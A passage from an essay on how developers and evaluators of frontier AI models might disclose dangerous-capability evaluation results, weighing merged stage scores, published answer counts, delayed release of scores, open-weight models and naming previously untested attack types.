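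An admitted gap is also of limited use to an attacker, because nobody has measured the model's ability there and the model might be useless at it. Saying "We did not test how attackers obtain materials" adds little to a public list of stages, but naming a specific untested way of obtaining a specific material could be a real hint.

Evaluators can reduce these risks by using coarser categories. For scores by stage, they could merge neighbouring stages or give a range instead of an exact figure. The Frontier Model Forum suggests something similar for the techniques that raise a model's score. Developers could publish only the hours they spent or their general approach.

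Merging stages can hide the ones with few graded answers, which readers most need to see. In the pilot of the bacterial benchmark, attack enhancement had 18 graded answers and delivery had 142. A combined category would have had 160, and readers would not have known that one part of it was barely tested. Publishing ranges instead, such as "fewer than 30" for attack enhancement and "more than 100" for delivery, would still have shown the problem. A good compromise would be to publish counts for every stage and combine only the scores, though readers could not tell whether a moderate combined score included one very high result.

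The other option is for a developer to publish the counts immediately and the scores by stage later. This would follow the Forum's approach to a model's specific weaknesses, which it says evaluators might share more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. The scores would come out long after the model's release, too late for outsiders to influence that decision, and the tests might be out of date by then. Outsiders could still use the scores to check whether the developer's earlier judgement was reasonable.

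Delay works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Zhang points out that developers can't recall these models or update their safeguards after release, so a score that showed where a model most helped an attacker could stay hazardous for as long as people used that model.

The best time to disclose a gap is probably after the evaluators have filled it. Google DeepMind came close to doing this when it extended its hacking challenges to all seven attack types, but it did not name the types that the old suite had missed. Naming them then would have given attackers very little, and it would have let outsiders reconsider the results of every model that Google had tested with the old suite.
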